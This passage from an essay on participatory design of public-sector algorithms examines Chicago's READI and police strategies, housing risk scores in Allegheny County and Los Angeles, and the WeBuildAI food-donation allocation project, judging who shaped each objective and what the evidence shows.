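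The outreach workers' knowledge came from the neighbourhoods, but they worked for outreach organizations. Bhatt and colleagues note that their referrals may reflect the limits of their social networks and pressure to fill caseloads. Like the villagers in Honduras who named their friends, they influenced whom the programme reached but not its goal. They also changed how the programme worked. They were originally meant only to recruit participants, but within weeks they were spending much of their time settling disputes and helping participants with housing and legal trouble, and READI made this support part of the programme.

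Bhatt and colleagues say that community workers and a Participant Advisory Council gave input on every part of READI. They do not say that the council could block a decision, and without that power its input counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

For *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (2025), Grewal, Kang and colleagues interviewed 99 current and former participants in 2022. Asked what the programme had been for, many gave answers that the trial's index did not cover. Although outreach workers had often recruited men by asking if they wanted a job, 70% of those interviewed saw READI mainly as a chance for personal growth. About 44% said it had helped them find work or get a professional licence. In about 40% of the interviews, participants brought up fatherhood without being asked, often as the reason they had decided to leave street life.

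These men might have written an objective that gave weight to steady work and being a good father as well as to avoiding violence. The interviews are better evidence of what the men valued than of what reduced shootings. They can't show that READI achieved those things, because former participants came to the study through outreach workers and other participants, who were more likely to know men who had stayed in touch. Of the 106 interviews by Grewal and colleagues, which included seven men from outside the programme, 78 were with men from North Lawndale. That was the only site where the trial's estimate pointed towards more violence among men offered READI, although the difference could be chance.

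### The case for involving the police

Neighbours who hear gunfire may care more about ending the shooting than about a participant's personal growth. If the objective is to end the shooting, there is good evidence for some kinds of police involvement. The best-known approach is focused deterrence, in which police, social services and respected residents concentrate on the small groups behind most shootings. They promise help to people who stop and swift enforcement against those who don't.

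Chicago had such a programme while the police list was in use. Between 2010 and 2013, its organizers invited members of feuding gang factions to hour-long meetings, which reached 438 people from 149 factions. Police warned them that after the next shooting by anyone in their group, they would use every available legal measure against the whole group. Mothers of murder victims asked them to stop, and service providers offered immediate help. Papachristos and Kirk compared the factions that attended with similar ones that did not, and found that those that attended had 23% fewer shootings and 32% fewer gunshot victims in the following year. Saunders and colleagues report that almost nobody on the first police list took part.

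Critics of the programme included a city councillor who objected to sitting down with "urban terrorists", and gang members and activists who accused the police of threatening people with punishment for what their associates did. The threat works by giving members a reason to restrain each other, so a member who has no influence over the others may still be punished for their violence. The activists' complaint is about the objective, because a count of shootings does not include the harm to that member.

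In *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale*, Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence, from Baltimore. They ask how a planner could reduce gun violence in the worst-affected communities while limiting the burdens of broad enforcement, which makes those burdens part of the objective. The city began its gun violence strategy in January 2022 in the Western police district, which had one of the highest homicide rates in the country. At weekly meetings, police and their partners identify people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. A small team, usually including a detective, an outreach worker and a community member, then tells them about the risk and offers services. Police and prosecutors pursue those they suspect of gun violence.

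Shootings and homicides in the district fell by about a third within 18 months, and carjackings by about 40%, compared with similar parts of Baltimore that did not yet have the strategy. The researchers found no sign that violence had moved elsewhere. Total arrests did not change, but arrests for serious violent crimes rose by 81%. People whom the team only warned and offered help had no detectable increase in arrests. Among those it had targeted for enforcement, arrests rose roughly tenfold or more in the first three months, mostly on weapons and drug-dealing charges.

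The study was not a randomized trial, and several of its authors, though not the first two, have worked with the city on the strategy. But it offers stronger evidence that a programme reduced shootings across a whole community than READI's trial could, because READI treated too few people in each neighbourhood to measure that. Evidence for services without police at this scale is harder to interpret. WTTW News' *Community Violence Intervention Investments Have Helped Reverse Chicago’s Shooting, Homicide Trends* describes a report that links spending on such services in Chicago to continued declines in shootings, but the spending was aimed at the most violent areas, where shootings had the most room to fall.

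Chicago's Strategic Subject List lacked most of what Baltimore's strategy provided, so Baltimore's results don't vindicate it. Chicago's commanders received names without a plan, and most people on the list received no offer of help. In Baltimore, officials decided whether each person should receive a warning and services or become a target for arrest, a distinction Chicago's first score could not make. Kapustin and colleagues could not separate the effects of arrests, warnings and services, so they could not tell whether Baltimore could have achieved the same decline with fewer arrests. Some of the targeted people they interviewed described changing their routines for fear of arrest, and others described making good use of the services. Residents known as "moral voices" helped deliver the message, but the police led the meetings where officials chose who would hear it.

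## Scoring homeless people for housing, and what they say the score should measure

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a homeless person needs a high score to get long-term housing, whereas in Chicago a high risk score could lead to a visit from a police commander. The federal government requires the county to assess people who become homeless and rank them for housing places. There are too few places. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), about 800 opened up in 2019, when staff assessed more than 2,000 eligible households.

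### How the Allegheny score works

The county used to rank people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which asked about self-harm, risky sex, and drug and alcohol use. The answers depended on what people remembered and were willing to share during a crisis. In August 2020 the county switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which calculates a score from government records.

When someone asks for housing in Allegheny County, software collects their records from the county's data warehouse, including past shelter stays, criminal charges, days in jail, mental and physical health care, child welfare referrals and benefits. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the county Department of Human Services' methodology report for the latest version, lists 796 possible inputs, 246 of which concern charges and jail.

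Four models then estimate the chance of four events over the next 12 months if the person does not get housing. Medicaid, in the last row, is public health insurance for people on low incomes.

| Predicted event | How common it was in the training data | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| A shelter stay or contact with street outreach | 31.6% | 1/2 |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 23.9% | 1/6 |
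| A jail booking | 15.6% | 1/6 |
| A mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid | 12.1% | 1/6 |

The models have to predict what would happen to people without housing, but the county has been housing the people with the highest scores. If many people with alarming histories did well because they were housed, a model trained on everyone might underestimate the risk for people with similar histories who are not housed. The county therefore trains the models only on people who did not get housing, and gives extra weight to those who resemble the people who did. In the usual form of this method, if three out of four people with a certain history got housing, the fourth would count as four people.

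The software converts each estimate into points and the total into a score from 1 to 10. A vacancy goes to the person or family with the highest score on the waiting list for that kind of home, though a staff member makes the final referral. In practice, single people with a score of 10 and families with 7 or more are the most likely to get a place.

Applicants cannot opt out if the county has enough data on them. Staff use a shorter questionnaire for the roughly 5% of people with too little data. They can also ask colleagues to reconsider a case when the score seems wrong.

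### How one more outcome changes who comes first

Until 2025 the score predicted only jail bookings, emergency room visits and mental health hospital stays, not future homelessness. The methodology report gives the points for some of the models' results, enough to compare two invented applicants. Applicant A has the highest possible risk of staying homeless and a fairly low risk of everything else. Applicant B has the highest possible risk of jail and of frequent emergency room visits, and a fairly low risk of the other two events.

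| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Jail booking | 1 | 5 |
| Emergency room visits | 1 | 5 |
| Mental health hospital stay | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for the three original outcomes** | **3** | **11** |
| Future homelessness | 15 | 3 |
| **Total for all four outcomes** | **18** | **14** |

B comes first under the original outcomes, but A comes first once the score includes homelessness, even though the applicants' circumstances and the predictions are the same in both cases.

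The county made the change because it had evidence that its housing programmes almost eliminate the risk of future homelessness. People who would otherwise stay homeless therefore have the most to gain from them. The change partly shifts the objective from serving the people at greatest risk to serving those whom housing would help most. But for jail and hospital use, the score still measures risk, and the county has not shown how much housing reduces that risk.

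The old score was very poor at identifying who would stay homeless. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that a score ranks a random person who later experiences an event above a random person who does not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5, while the old score achieved 0.54 for homelessness and the new one achieves 0.68. The new score lost little accuracy on the other outcomes. Among people scoring 8 to 10, the share who would become or stay homeless rose from 41% to 56%, while the shares with a jail booking or frequent emergency room visits stayed at 28% and 34%.

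But the change also moved housing from women to men. The share of men rose from 68% to 77% among single people with a score of 10, and from 17% to 29% among heads of families scoring 7 to 10. The county's conclusion that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources" fairly describes the results by race but not by gender.

The county attributes the shift to men's higher risk of homelessness over a year, 38% compared with 26% for women. Part of that gap could arise because the county counts only shelter stays and contacts with outreach teams, so a woman who sleeps on a friend's sofa or returns to a violent partner does not count as homeless. The county does refer people who are homeless because of domestic violence to specialist programmes with reserved beds.

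The new objective also has little effect for people with sparse records. Researchers designed the shorter questionnaire to predict the three original outcomes, and its AUC for homelessness is only 0.55.

### The case for ranking by risk

With 800 places for 2,000 households, the county has to turn most households away whether or not it uses a model. First come, first served would favour people who can keep appointments and fill in forms, and leaving the choice to caseworkers would favour people whose caseworkers are persuasive. Ranking by risk at least gives each choice a reason that others can examine.

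Prediction also helps because many people leave homelessness without a place in long-term housing. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* reports that most shelter residents leave within weeks. The county has built a separate model to predict who will stay for a long time. It estimates that housing the people at highest risk would prevent about 2.4 times as many shelter days per home as housing the average resident. This is a large difference when homes are so scarce, but the calculation assumes that the county should minimize shelter days.

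The Allegheny score is also more accurate than the VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire it replaced. Among the tenth of people it ranks highest, 58% use a shelter or meet an outreach team within a year. The VI-SPDAT's figure was 31%, about the same as for everyone assessed. The county also checked an earlier version of the score against deaths, which the model had not been trained to predict, and found that people in the top tenth were about twice as likely as the rest to die within a year. These results are good evidence that the score identifies people in serious danger, but they do not show which dangers it misses.

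### Eight comic strips about the score

For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), Kuo, Jones and colleagues asked people who lived or worked with a housing score what they thought of its design. They use a pseudonym for the tool and do not name the county, but the official documents they cite are Allegheny's. The score then predicted only the three original outcomes.

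The study had 21 participants. Twelve were or had been homeless, four were county outreach workers who ran the tool every day, and five worked for non-profit services. Each met privately with a researcher for an average of 108 minutes and received $60.

The researchers drew a comic strip for each of eight stages of the tool's design, including choosing the problem to solve, the data to use and the outcome to predict. Each strip opened with a decision the developers had faced. The next panel was blank, and participants said how they would make the decision. They then heard a few anonymous answers from other participants and saw a final panel showing what the county had done.

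The strips needed little reading, and they used a character whose gender was not stated, so participants could discuss painful subjects without talking about themselves. The sessions were private, so homeless people did not have to criticize the tool in front of the workers who ran it. County staff checked that the strips were accurate.

Some participants rejected ranking because they saw housing as a right or thought the county should spend its money on preventing homelessness. Others accepted ranking but objected to what the score measured. One man who had been homeless thought it favoured "people that are causing problems for others in society" over people who were suffering inwardly. A service provider pointed out that hospital stays and similar events cost public agencies money, and suspected the score measured those costs more than harm to people.

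A night in jail or a psychiatric emergency harms the person and costs the county money, and the results on deaths suggest that the score reflects danger to the person. But the county chose these outcomes from agency records, and agencies tend to record what they pay for. Participants suggested judging the system by whether people kept their homes and found satisfying work, which would require the county to keep track of people after housing them.

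Another complaint was that people had to deteriorate before they qualified. One service provider argued that a 25-year-old woman who had just lost her home could be in more danger than someone with years of experience on the street, yet would score close to zero.

### What the records miss

Participants also explained why the same record could mean different things. Some people go to an emergency room to get out of the cold. Others stop going even though their health is probably getting worse. As one county worker put it, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need." A weekly visitor, for example, may drop out of contact and turn out to have moved into a tent.

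One man described going to hospital in severe pain and leaving after staff searched him three times, apparently because his record led them to expect drugs. A woman said doctors missed her cancer because they thought she wanted opioids. Each visit that such people avoid lowers their predicted risk. Free clinics and street medical teams may not record the care they give, and people hiding from a violent partner may give false details.

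Some of these gaps are large by the county's own figures. The county could train the two health models only on people enrolled in Medicaid, which excluded 24% of the assessments. Adding homelessness as an outcome does not solve the problem, because someone who avoids both shelters and outreach teams does not count as homeless.

County workers described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored 3. A worker had to make a special request to get him considered. Workers could also run the alternative questionnaire when they doubted a score, but they said the county discouraged it. They did not know how the tool weighted its inputs, and one said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

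Participants disagreed about whether the tool should consider race. One service provider asked how a tool could be fair if it ignored the discrimination that Black people face, while several homeless participants, including an African American, preferred a process that did not consider race. The county's documents are inconsistent on whether the current version uses race. The FAQs say that the model does not, but the methodology report lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic inputs, 29 of which the homelessness model uses.

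The study had only 21 participants, so it can identify faults in the tool but cannot show how many homeless people share a given view. The researchers also found their homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so they were unlikely to meet people who avoid services. Participants thought the score was most likely to miss this group.

### How the county has responded

Before launching the score, the county held five focus groups with homeless people. Participants welcomed the end of the intrusive questions but worried about wrong or missing data. The county responded with data checks and the shorter questionnaire. Clients also wanted to know where they stood on the waiting list. In January 2026 the county was still "considering how to improve" the way it shares that information.

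Participants in Kuo and colleagues' study said the county had not followed up on those early meetings. One service provider recalled that, under the old questionnaire, providers could discuss at least once a year whether to add questions. The county's list of meetings about the new score ends in May 2020, three months before the launch. On Arnstein's ladder, homeless people went from being consulted about the tool to being, at best, informed about it.

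In *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied in detail to one outside challenge, a review of the model's accuracy and fairness by the firm Eticas. This is close to contestation, since someone with authority responded, but the challenger was a professional reviewer, not a person the score had ranked.

Some service providers who took part in the comic-strip study later contacted the county, hoping to improve the tool. The 2025 update partly met their objections by cutting the combined weight of jail and hospital use to half. But the methodology report justifies that change in terms of what housing achieves and does not mention the study, so there is no sign that the participants caused it.

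### A redesigned questionnaire in Los Angeles

Los Angeles also used the VI-SPDAT, and its housing shortage is worse. Stern (2024) reported in Vox that about 17,000 people were waiting for permanent supportive housing. Black residents make up 9% of the population but 30% of homeless people, and in 2018 a committee on homelessness among them asked for research into whether the questionnaire treated them unequally. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes the three-year project that followed. Eric Rice led it, as he had led the HIV trial, but this time the researchers published a detailed record of what their community advisory board did.

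They chose the board from 47 applicants, giving priority to people who had been homeless. One of its 20 members co-chaired it with a researcher. About 73% of members had experienced homelessness and 59% worked for homelessness services, with some in both groups. A separate planning group of about 15 people represented funders, public agencies and the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which ran the housing system.

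| Decision | The board's role |
|---|---|
| The project's goals | None, because funders and LAHSA had set them before the board existed |
| What the score should predict | Advised, with the planning group, on options available in county records |
| How many questions to ask | Persuaded the researchers, with the planning group, to restore questions that the algorithm had dropped |
| How to word and ask the questions | Rewrote them, voted on versions and tested them in role plays until it agreed with the researchers |
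| Whether to adopt the tool, and who gets which housing | None, because the project left this to LAHSA and other agencies |

The board was close to a partner in deciding the wording, but it was mainly consulted on the objective. The resulting outcome measure resembles Allegheny's original three. It records, yes or no, whether a person has at least one of these within two years: an emergency or inpatient visit to a county health facility, a mental health crisis stay, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, or death. A single emergency room visit therefore counts as much as dying. People who have been homeless might have preferred a different measure, but they could choose only from events that county agencies had recorded.

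The new tool has 19 questions instead of 35. The algorithm needed only nine of them, but the board and planning group had the rest put back because they thought the shorter version left out important parts of people's lives. Adding them hardly affected accuracy. Several questions now include a promise that a "yes" will not lead to punishment, and staff no longer ask them at a first meeting. Most answers are worth one point, but more than 24 hours in custody during the past six months is worth five, the most of any question. An algorithm trained to predict jail bookings will give weight to past ones, so the objective still affects who gets priority, even with more considerate wording.

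### How well the new questions work

The new scoring had an AUC of 0.60 on assessments from 2015 to 2018, compared with 0.54 for the VI-SPDAT. A version designed only for accuracy reached 0.64, but the researchers gave up some accuracy to reduce racial gaps.

They measured those gaps with the generalized false negative rate, E[1 − p | Y = 1], where p is a person's predicted chance of an adverse event and Y = 1 means the event happened. The rate is high when a tool gives low risk estimates to people who later come to harm. Under the VI-SPDAT it was 54% for white clients and 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients, so among people who came to harm, the tool underestimated risk more for Black clients on average. The new scoring cut that difference to 0.7 points, and the difference for Latino clients from 3.2 points to 0.2.

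Community pressure made racial fairness a goal of the project, and statistical adjustments then achieved it. But the test used people's answers to the old questions, so it does not show how well the reworded questions predict harm. In a pilot, 49 clients and 18 case managers tried the new wording and generally preferred it, but the pilot tested only whether the tool was practical and acceptable. Los Angeles County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, a notice for sessions in April 2026, confirms that the 19-question tool has replaced the old questionnaire for adults.

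A questionnaire also lets people decide what to disclose, but a score based on one is considerably less accurate. When the researchers added data from county health, benefits and justice agencies, they reached an AUC of 0.83. A county that wants the most accurate ranking has a strong reason to use such records, as Allegheny does, but applicants then no longer control what the score takes into account.

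### Help before people lose their homes

A programme in the San Francisco Bay Area gives people money before they become homeless, which is closer to what some of Kuo and colleagues' participants wanted. In 2021 the non-profit All Home convened a working group to design the programme and a screening tool. Klingmann and Gross (2026), in *Serving Highest Needs*, examined about 55,000 applications made in six cities and counties up to July 2025.

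The tool gives priority to anyone who scores above a threshold or has been homeless in the past two years, and 61% of applications qualified. Black applicants, young adults and households with children were more likely to qualify. Compared with other poor renters with high housing costs, applicants were more likely to be Black and of working age. Older renters may therefore be missing out because they do not apply, and changing the score would not fix that.

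These figures show whom the programme favours but not whether it favours the right people. Klingmann and Gross cite earlier research in which many applicants who seemed at high risk avoided homelessness without help. As with the American scheme for the unemployed, the people at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most from help.

### How strict ranking widens gaps

Even a score that everyone accepts can produce very unequal results when homes are scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways to use risk categories. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the highest category before anyone in the next. Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share of the places. Moon and Guha assume that everyone within a category has the same chance of getting a place, so any gap between groups comes from the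 categories and the allocation rule.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women need homes. The high-risk category has 18 men and 2 women, the middle one has 42 men and 38 women, and the low-risk one has 40 men and 60 women. Strict ranking gives these results:

| Homes available | Men housed | Women housed | Men's chance compared with women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 times |
| 40 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 2.5 times |
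| 20 | 18% | 2% | 9 times |

As homes become scarcer, the gap between men's and women's chances shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, but men's relative advantage grows sixfold. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking this relative disparity can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. An agency that reported only the percentage-point gap could claim progress while women's chances almost disappeared.

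Now suppose the agency reserves half of the homes for the high-risk category, 30% for the middle and 20% for the low-risk. With 20 homes, it would house about 14% of the men and 6% of the women, so men's chance would be 2.2 times women's. The ratio would be the same with 40 homes. But with 20 homes, half of the people at highest risk would go without while four homes went to people at the lowest risk. Whether that is fairer depends on how much more danger the highest-risk people face and how much people trust the score to measure it.

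Allegheny combines the two approaches by reserving some homes for families, veterans and young adults, and ranking people by score within each list. Among single people, men hold 77% of the top scores. If they make up an even larger share of those at the very highest risk, cutting the number of homes could widen the relative gap between men and women.

Los Angeles may face such a cut. According to LAHSA, the federal housing department announced on 11 June 2026 that it would immediately suspend all funding to LAHSA and the wider Los Angeles homelessness system. The advisory board had helped decide how to ask people about their lives, but it had no say over the number of homes.

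## A food charity that let its stakeholders vote on the allocation rule

The advisory board in Los Angeles helped to word a housing questionnaire but had little say over what the score should predict. At 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, researchers went further and had people involved in the charity's work build the formula that ranks the possible recipients of each food donation. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how they did this over a year and what the formula would have changed.

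When a shop or caterer has surplus food, it calls the charity. A dispatcher at the charity chooses a non-profit, such as a food pantry or shelter, to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose for convenience, so 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted a planner that would save dispatchers' time and spread the food more evenly. However, donors are often in wealthier areas, so a planner that always chose the nearest organization would shorten volunteers' drives but leave poorer neighbourhoods with less food. The staff were unsure how to balance distance against need, so they were willing to ask others.

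### Who took part

The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers accepted people in the order they replied while checking that they had varied experience. The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteer drivers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. One was Asian and the rest were white. Of the 16 who answered a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers paid participants $10 an hour, and 15 completed all the individual sessions.

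The people who eat the food had no vote. Staff at the recipient organizations were supposed to represent their interests, though one of the eight recipient organizations with a vote was an animal shelter. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, so they have no experience of the competing demands on the service. The charity also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. The lack of contact details is a real obstacle, but the first reason is weak, because someone can have a view on whether need should count for more than distance without knowing how the food is delivered.

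### From paired choices to a personal formula

The researchers first needed a list of factors. They drew it from an earlier study of the charity by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, which included interviews with some clients. They kept eight factors that people had mentioned often and that had reliable data:

- travel time
- the number of clients an organization serves
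- the poverty rate in its clients' neighbourhood
- the typical income there
- access to fresh food there
- the time since its last donation
- its total donations over three months
- whether the food is of a common or uncommon type

Stakeholders had also mentioned how quickly an organization could hand out food, but this was not on the list. The researchers left out addresses and types of organization because these might hint at clients' race, sex or age and prompt biased answers.

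Each participant then spent an hour choosing between pairs of invented organizations. One might be 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty, and the other 40 minutes away in an area with 50%. Participants answered 40 to 50 such questions and explained their reasoning aloud.

Software used the answers to fit a formula for each participant. If x is the list of an organization's factor values and β is the list of weights that the participant seems to give them, the organization's score is β·x, the sum of each value times its weight. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds a random error to each score. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the project's researchers, gives each error a variance of 1/2. The difference between two errors then has a variance of 1, and the chance that the participant chooses x over y is

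P(x over y) = Φ(β·x − β·y)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose someone gives poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant pantry in a poor area (poverty 0.8, travel 0.6) scores 1.0, and a nearby one in a richer area (0.3 and 0.1) scores 0.5. The model predicts that this person will choose the distant pantry Φ(0.5), or about 69%, of the time. Fitting means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

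Participants could then correct the result. Fifteen of them wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor, tried it on a few pairs and adjusted it. One, who had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing the rule that size should not matter. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their fitted formula. Finally, the researchers tested the fitted formula and the handwritten rule on 50 new questions and went through every case where the two disagreed, without revealing which was which. For the 14 participants with full results, the fitted formula predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rule 78%. Ten people chose the fitted formula and five chose the rule they had written.

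Some participants chose a rule for reasons other than accuracy. A man from a recipient organization kept his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a fitted formula that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should start from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. A staff member found that the paired questions made her think about daily operations, so her fitted formula favoured short journeys, while the rule she wrote herself favoured poor areas. She kept the fitted formula because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The same person can therefore produce two different objectives, and whoever designs the questions influences which one the planner receives.

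### Combining the rankings

For each donation, all 23 formulas rank every eligible organization, and the planner combines the rankings by Borda count. If there are m organizations, each formula gives m − 1 points to the organization it ranks first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The organization with the most points comes first.

Suppose three donors rank three organizations A, B, C, and two recipients rank them C, B, A. A first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0.

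| Organization | Points with equal votes | Points if recipients' votes count double |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 8 |

The order has reversed even though nobody's preferences changed. If each recipient's vote counts w times as much as a donor's, the scores are 6 for A, 3 + 2w for B and 4w for C. All three tie when w is 1.5. Below that A wins, and above it C wins. The relative weights of the groups are therefore part of the objective, much as the inequality-aversion parameter is in fair influence maximization. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course text, makes the general point that anyone who learns from people's preferences must decide how to weigh them.

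The list of options also affects which organization wins. Suppose the list gains a fourth organization, D, which the donors rank last and the recipients rank third, just above A. With equal votes and 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, A and C each score 9, B scores 10 and D scores 2. B now wins because D was added, even though D had no chance of winning. In Pittsburgh the charity's database determined which organizations were on the list.

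The researchers asked participants how much each group's vote should count and averaged the answers. All but one participant thought some groups' votes should count more than others'.

| Group | Participants | Group's share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

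One staff member's formula therefore counted about five times as much as a formula from someone at a recipient organization. Participants gave staff the most weight because they run the service and know all of it, and even the donors ranked donors last or tied for last. The weights have some legitimacy because the groups that lost influence agreed to them. But the clients, whose food depends on the result, had no part in the agreement.

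Procaccia also gives a technical reason for using the Borda count. The fitted formulas contain errors, but these are unlikely to reverse the order of two organizations whose true scores are far enough apart.

### What the rule would have changed

Lee and colleagues ran the rule on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled between March and August 2018, with 380 organizations eligible to receive them. They compared the resulting allocations with those the dispatchers had made.

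| | Dispatchers | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organization (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of organizations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the clients live | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Under the voting rule, food would have gone to more organizations, in somewhat poorer areas, after slightly shorter drives. The charity had feared that fairness would lengthen journeys, but the dispatchers' choices left room to improve both fairness and distance. A sensible formula written by one staff member might therefore also have beaten them. Lee and colleagues conclude that participation improved the distribution, but they compared the voting rule only with the dispatchers and with random choice, which spread donations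 even more evenly than the rule did (a Gini index of 32). Because they did not test a formula built without participation, the result is good evidence for using a formula but little evidence about whether voting on it helped.

The Gini index also gives every organization equal weight, whatever its size. One food pantry in the study served 500 people a month, and an after-school programme served 20. If each received the same number of carloads, the children would get 25 times as much food per head. The simulation checked only that an organization was open and accepted the type of food being donated, but a dispatcher who phones may find that nobody answers or that the fridge is full.

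All the participants said that the charity's openness and concern for fairness made them trust it and the planner more. Eight came to view the charity more favourably, some because they had discovered how hard the choices were. Staff learned that volunteers cared less about driving time than they had assumed. Nearly everyone was glad that a dispatcher would still make the final choice from the planner's top twelve suggestions. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less when she saw that the staff's formulas gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, although she still considered the planner fair. The participants were a small group who had volunteered to help, and the researchers had no comparison group.

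### What the charity used in the end

The voting rule was tested on historical data. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2019 that deployment would be their next step, but in a 2026 lecture Procaccia still presented the results as performance on historical data.

A simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, did go into daily use. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes it as a feature of the software that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use, and traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the earlier project. The tool removes organizations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. It has no data on food insecurity, because the available figures don't cover every area where the charities work. The description does not mention votes or group weights.

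The charity's staff had given the most weight to distance and time since the last donation. Donors, recipients and volunteers had tended to give the need-related factors about as much weight as these two. The tool in use therefore looks more like the staff's formula than the combined one. The lack of data is a reasonable explanation, and a two-factor ranking is easier to maintain in many cities than 23 personal formulas. But the software gives no weight to poverty, a factor that one volunteer worried staff were underweighting.

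The tool may still help small organizations. Ridge reports in *People over algorithms* that sites in the lowest quarter for donations now receive twice as many as before the feature launched. But Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no comparison group. Sites at the bottom of any ranking tend to rise afterwards because some were there through bad luck, so the tool probably caused only part of the increase.

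### Consultation that leaves power where it was

Critics of participatory design have long warned of projects that collect people's views but leave the decision with whoever already held it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They describe how public workshops can become a performance when cities require them for planning permission but experts are free to ignore what they hear. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, find a precedent in British colonial Africa, where officials governed through local chiefs and used the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy.

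Recent reviews repeat the charge. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarizes it as the claim that participation manufactures consent for decisions that others have made undemocratically. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, warn that participatory design can reinforce power imbalances even when designers mean well. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, finds that participation can leave authority unchanged or make it look more legitimate.

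The Pittsburgh results show how this could happen without bad faith. Participants' trust in the charity rose before the rule had allocated any donations, so the increase did not depend on their having changed anything. An organization that wanted only the trust could run the same sessions and discard the rule.

One response is to keep records that make this visible. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger of who took part, how organizers recruited them, and whether their contributions changed the system. In Pittsburgh, such a ledger could have recorded why the need-related factors in the study were missing from the software. By the paper's own account, a ledger doesn't shift power and could encourage organizations to fill in fields for appearance's sake, so it also calls for independent oversight.

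Outsiders also need a standard to judge the record by. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, report enormous variation in what designers call participation. Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, question whether people who answer structured questions about their preferences have taken part in design, and set out ten axes for evaluating their role. In WeBuildAI, participants did more than answer structured questions, since they could rewrite their formulas and set the weights between groups. But the charity remained free to use something else, so their role on Arnstein's ladder was still advice rather than control.

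### Unpaid work and missing people

Sloane and colleagues argue that participation is often unpaid work. People who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human, for instance, label data for companies without being asked for their consent. Sloane and colleagues want organizations to seek consent, offer an alternative and pay those who agree. By that standard, WeBuildAI did reasonably well on consent and less well on pay. It paid $10 an hour, while Kuo and colleagues paid people about $33 an hour to discuss the Allegheny housing score.

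Low pay also affects who can come. Birhane and colleagues observe that every invitation excludes someone, typically the worst-off, such as people who can't read well, have no spare time or don't know the right people. The volunteers in Pittsburgh needed a car and free hours to join the service, and many food pantry clients have no reliable phone or email.

Organizers can reduce this imbalance in participation. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit clients and members of minorities directly in the next version. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, suggest shorter sessions, transport and childcare. Adjusting voting weights afterwards can't make up for a group's absence, because a group with no participants has no rankings to weight.

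### Preferences shaped by scarcity

Robertson and Salehi's main objection applies even if everyone takes part. They studied San Francisco's public schools, where from 2011 families ranked the schools they wanted and an algorithm satisfied those rankings as far as places allowed. The district had hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access, but by 2018 it had voted to redesign the system, partly because families' choices were segregated by race and income. The schools would have stayed segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

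The rankings were a poor guide to what families needed. Parents had 72 elementary schools to research, which took time that some didn't have. A family without a car might rank a weaker school first because no bus went to the better one, and the algorithm would count that family as fully satisfied. The mothers in Arnstein's account who asked for playgrounds had limited their requests in a similar way, but here the limited choices became input to an optimizer.

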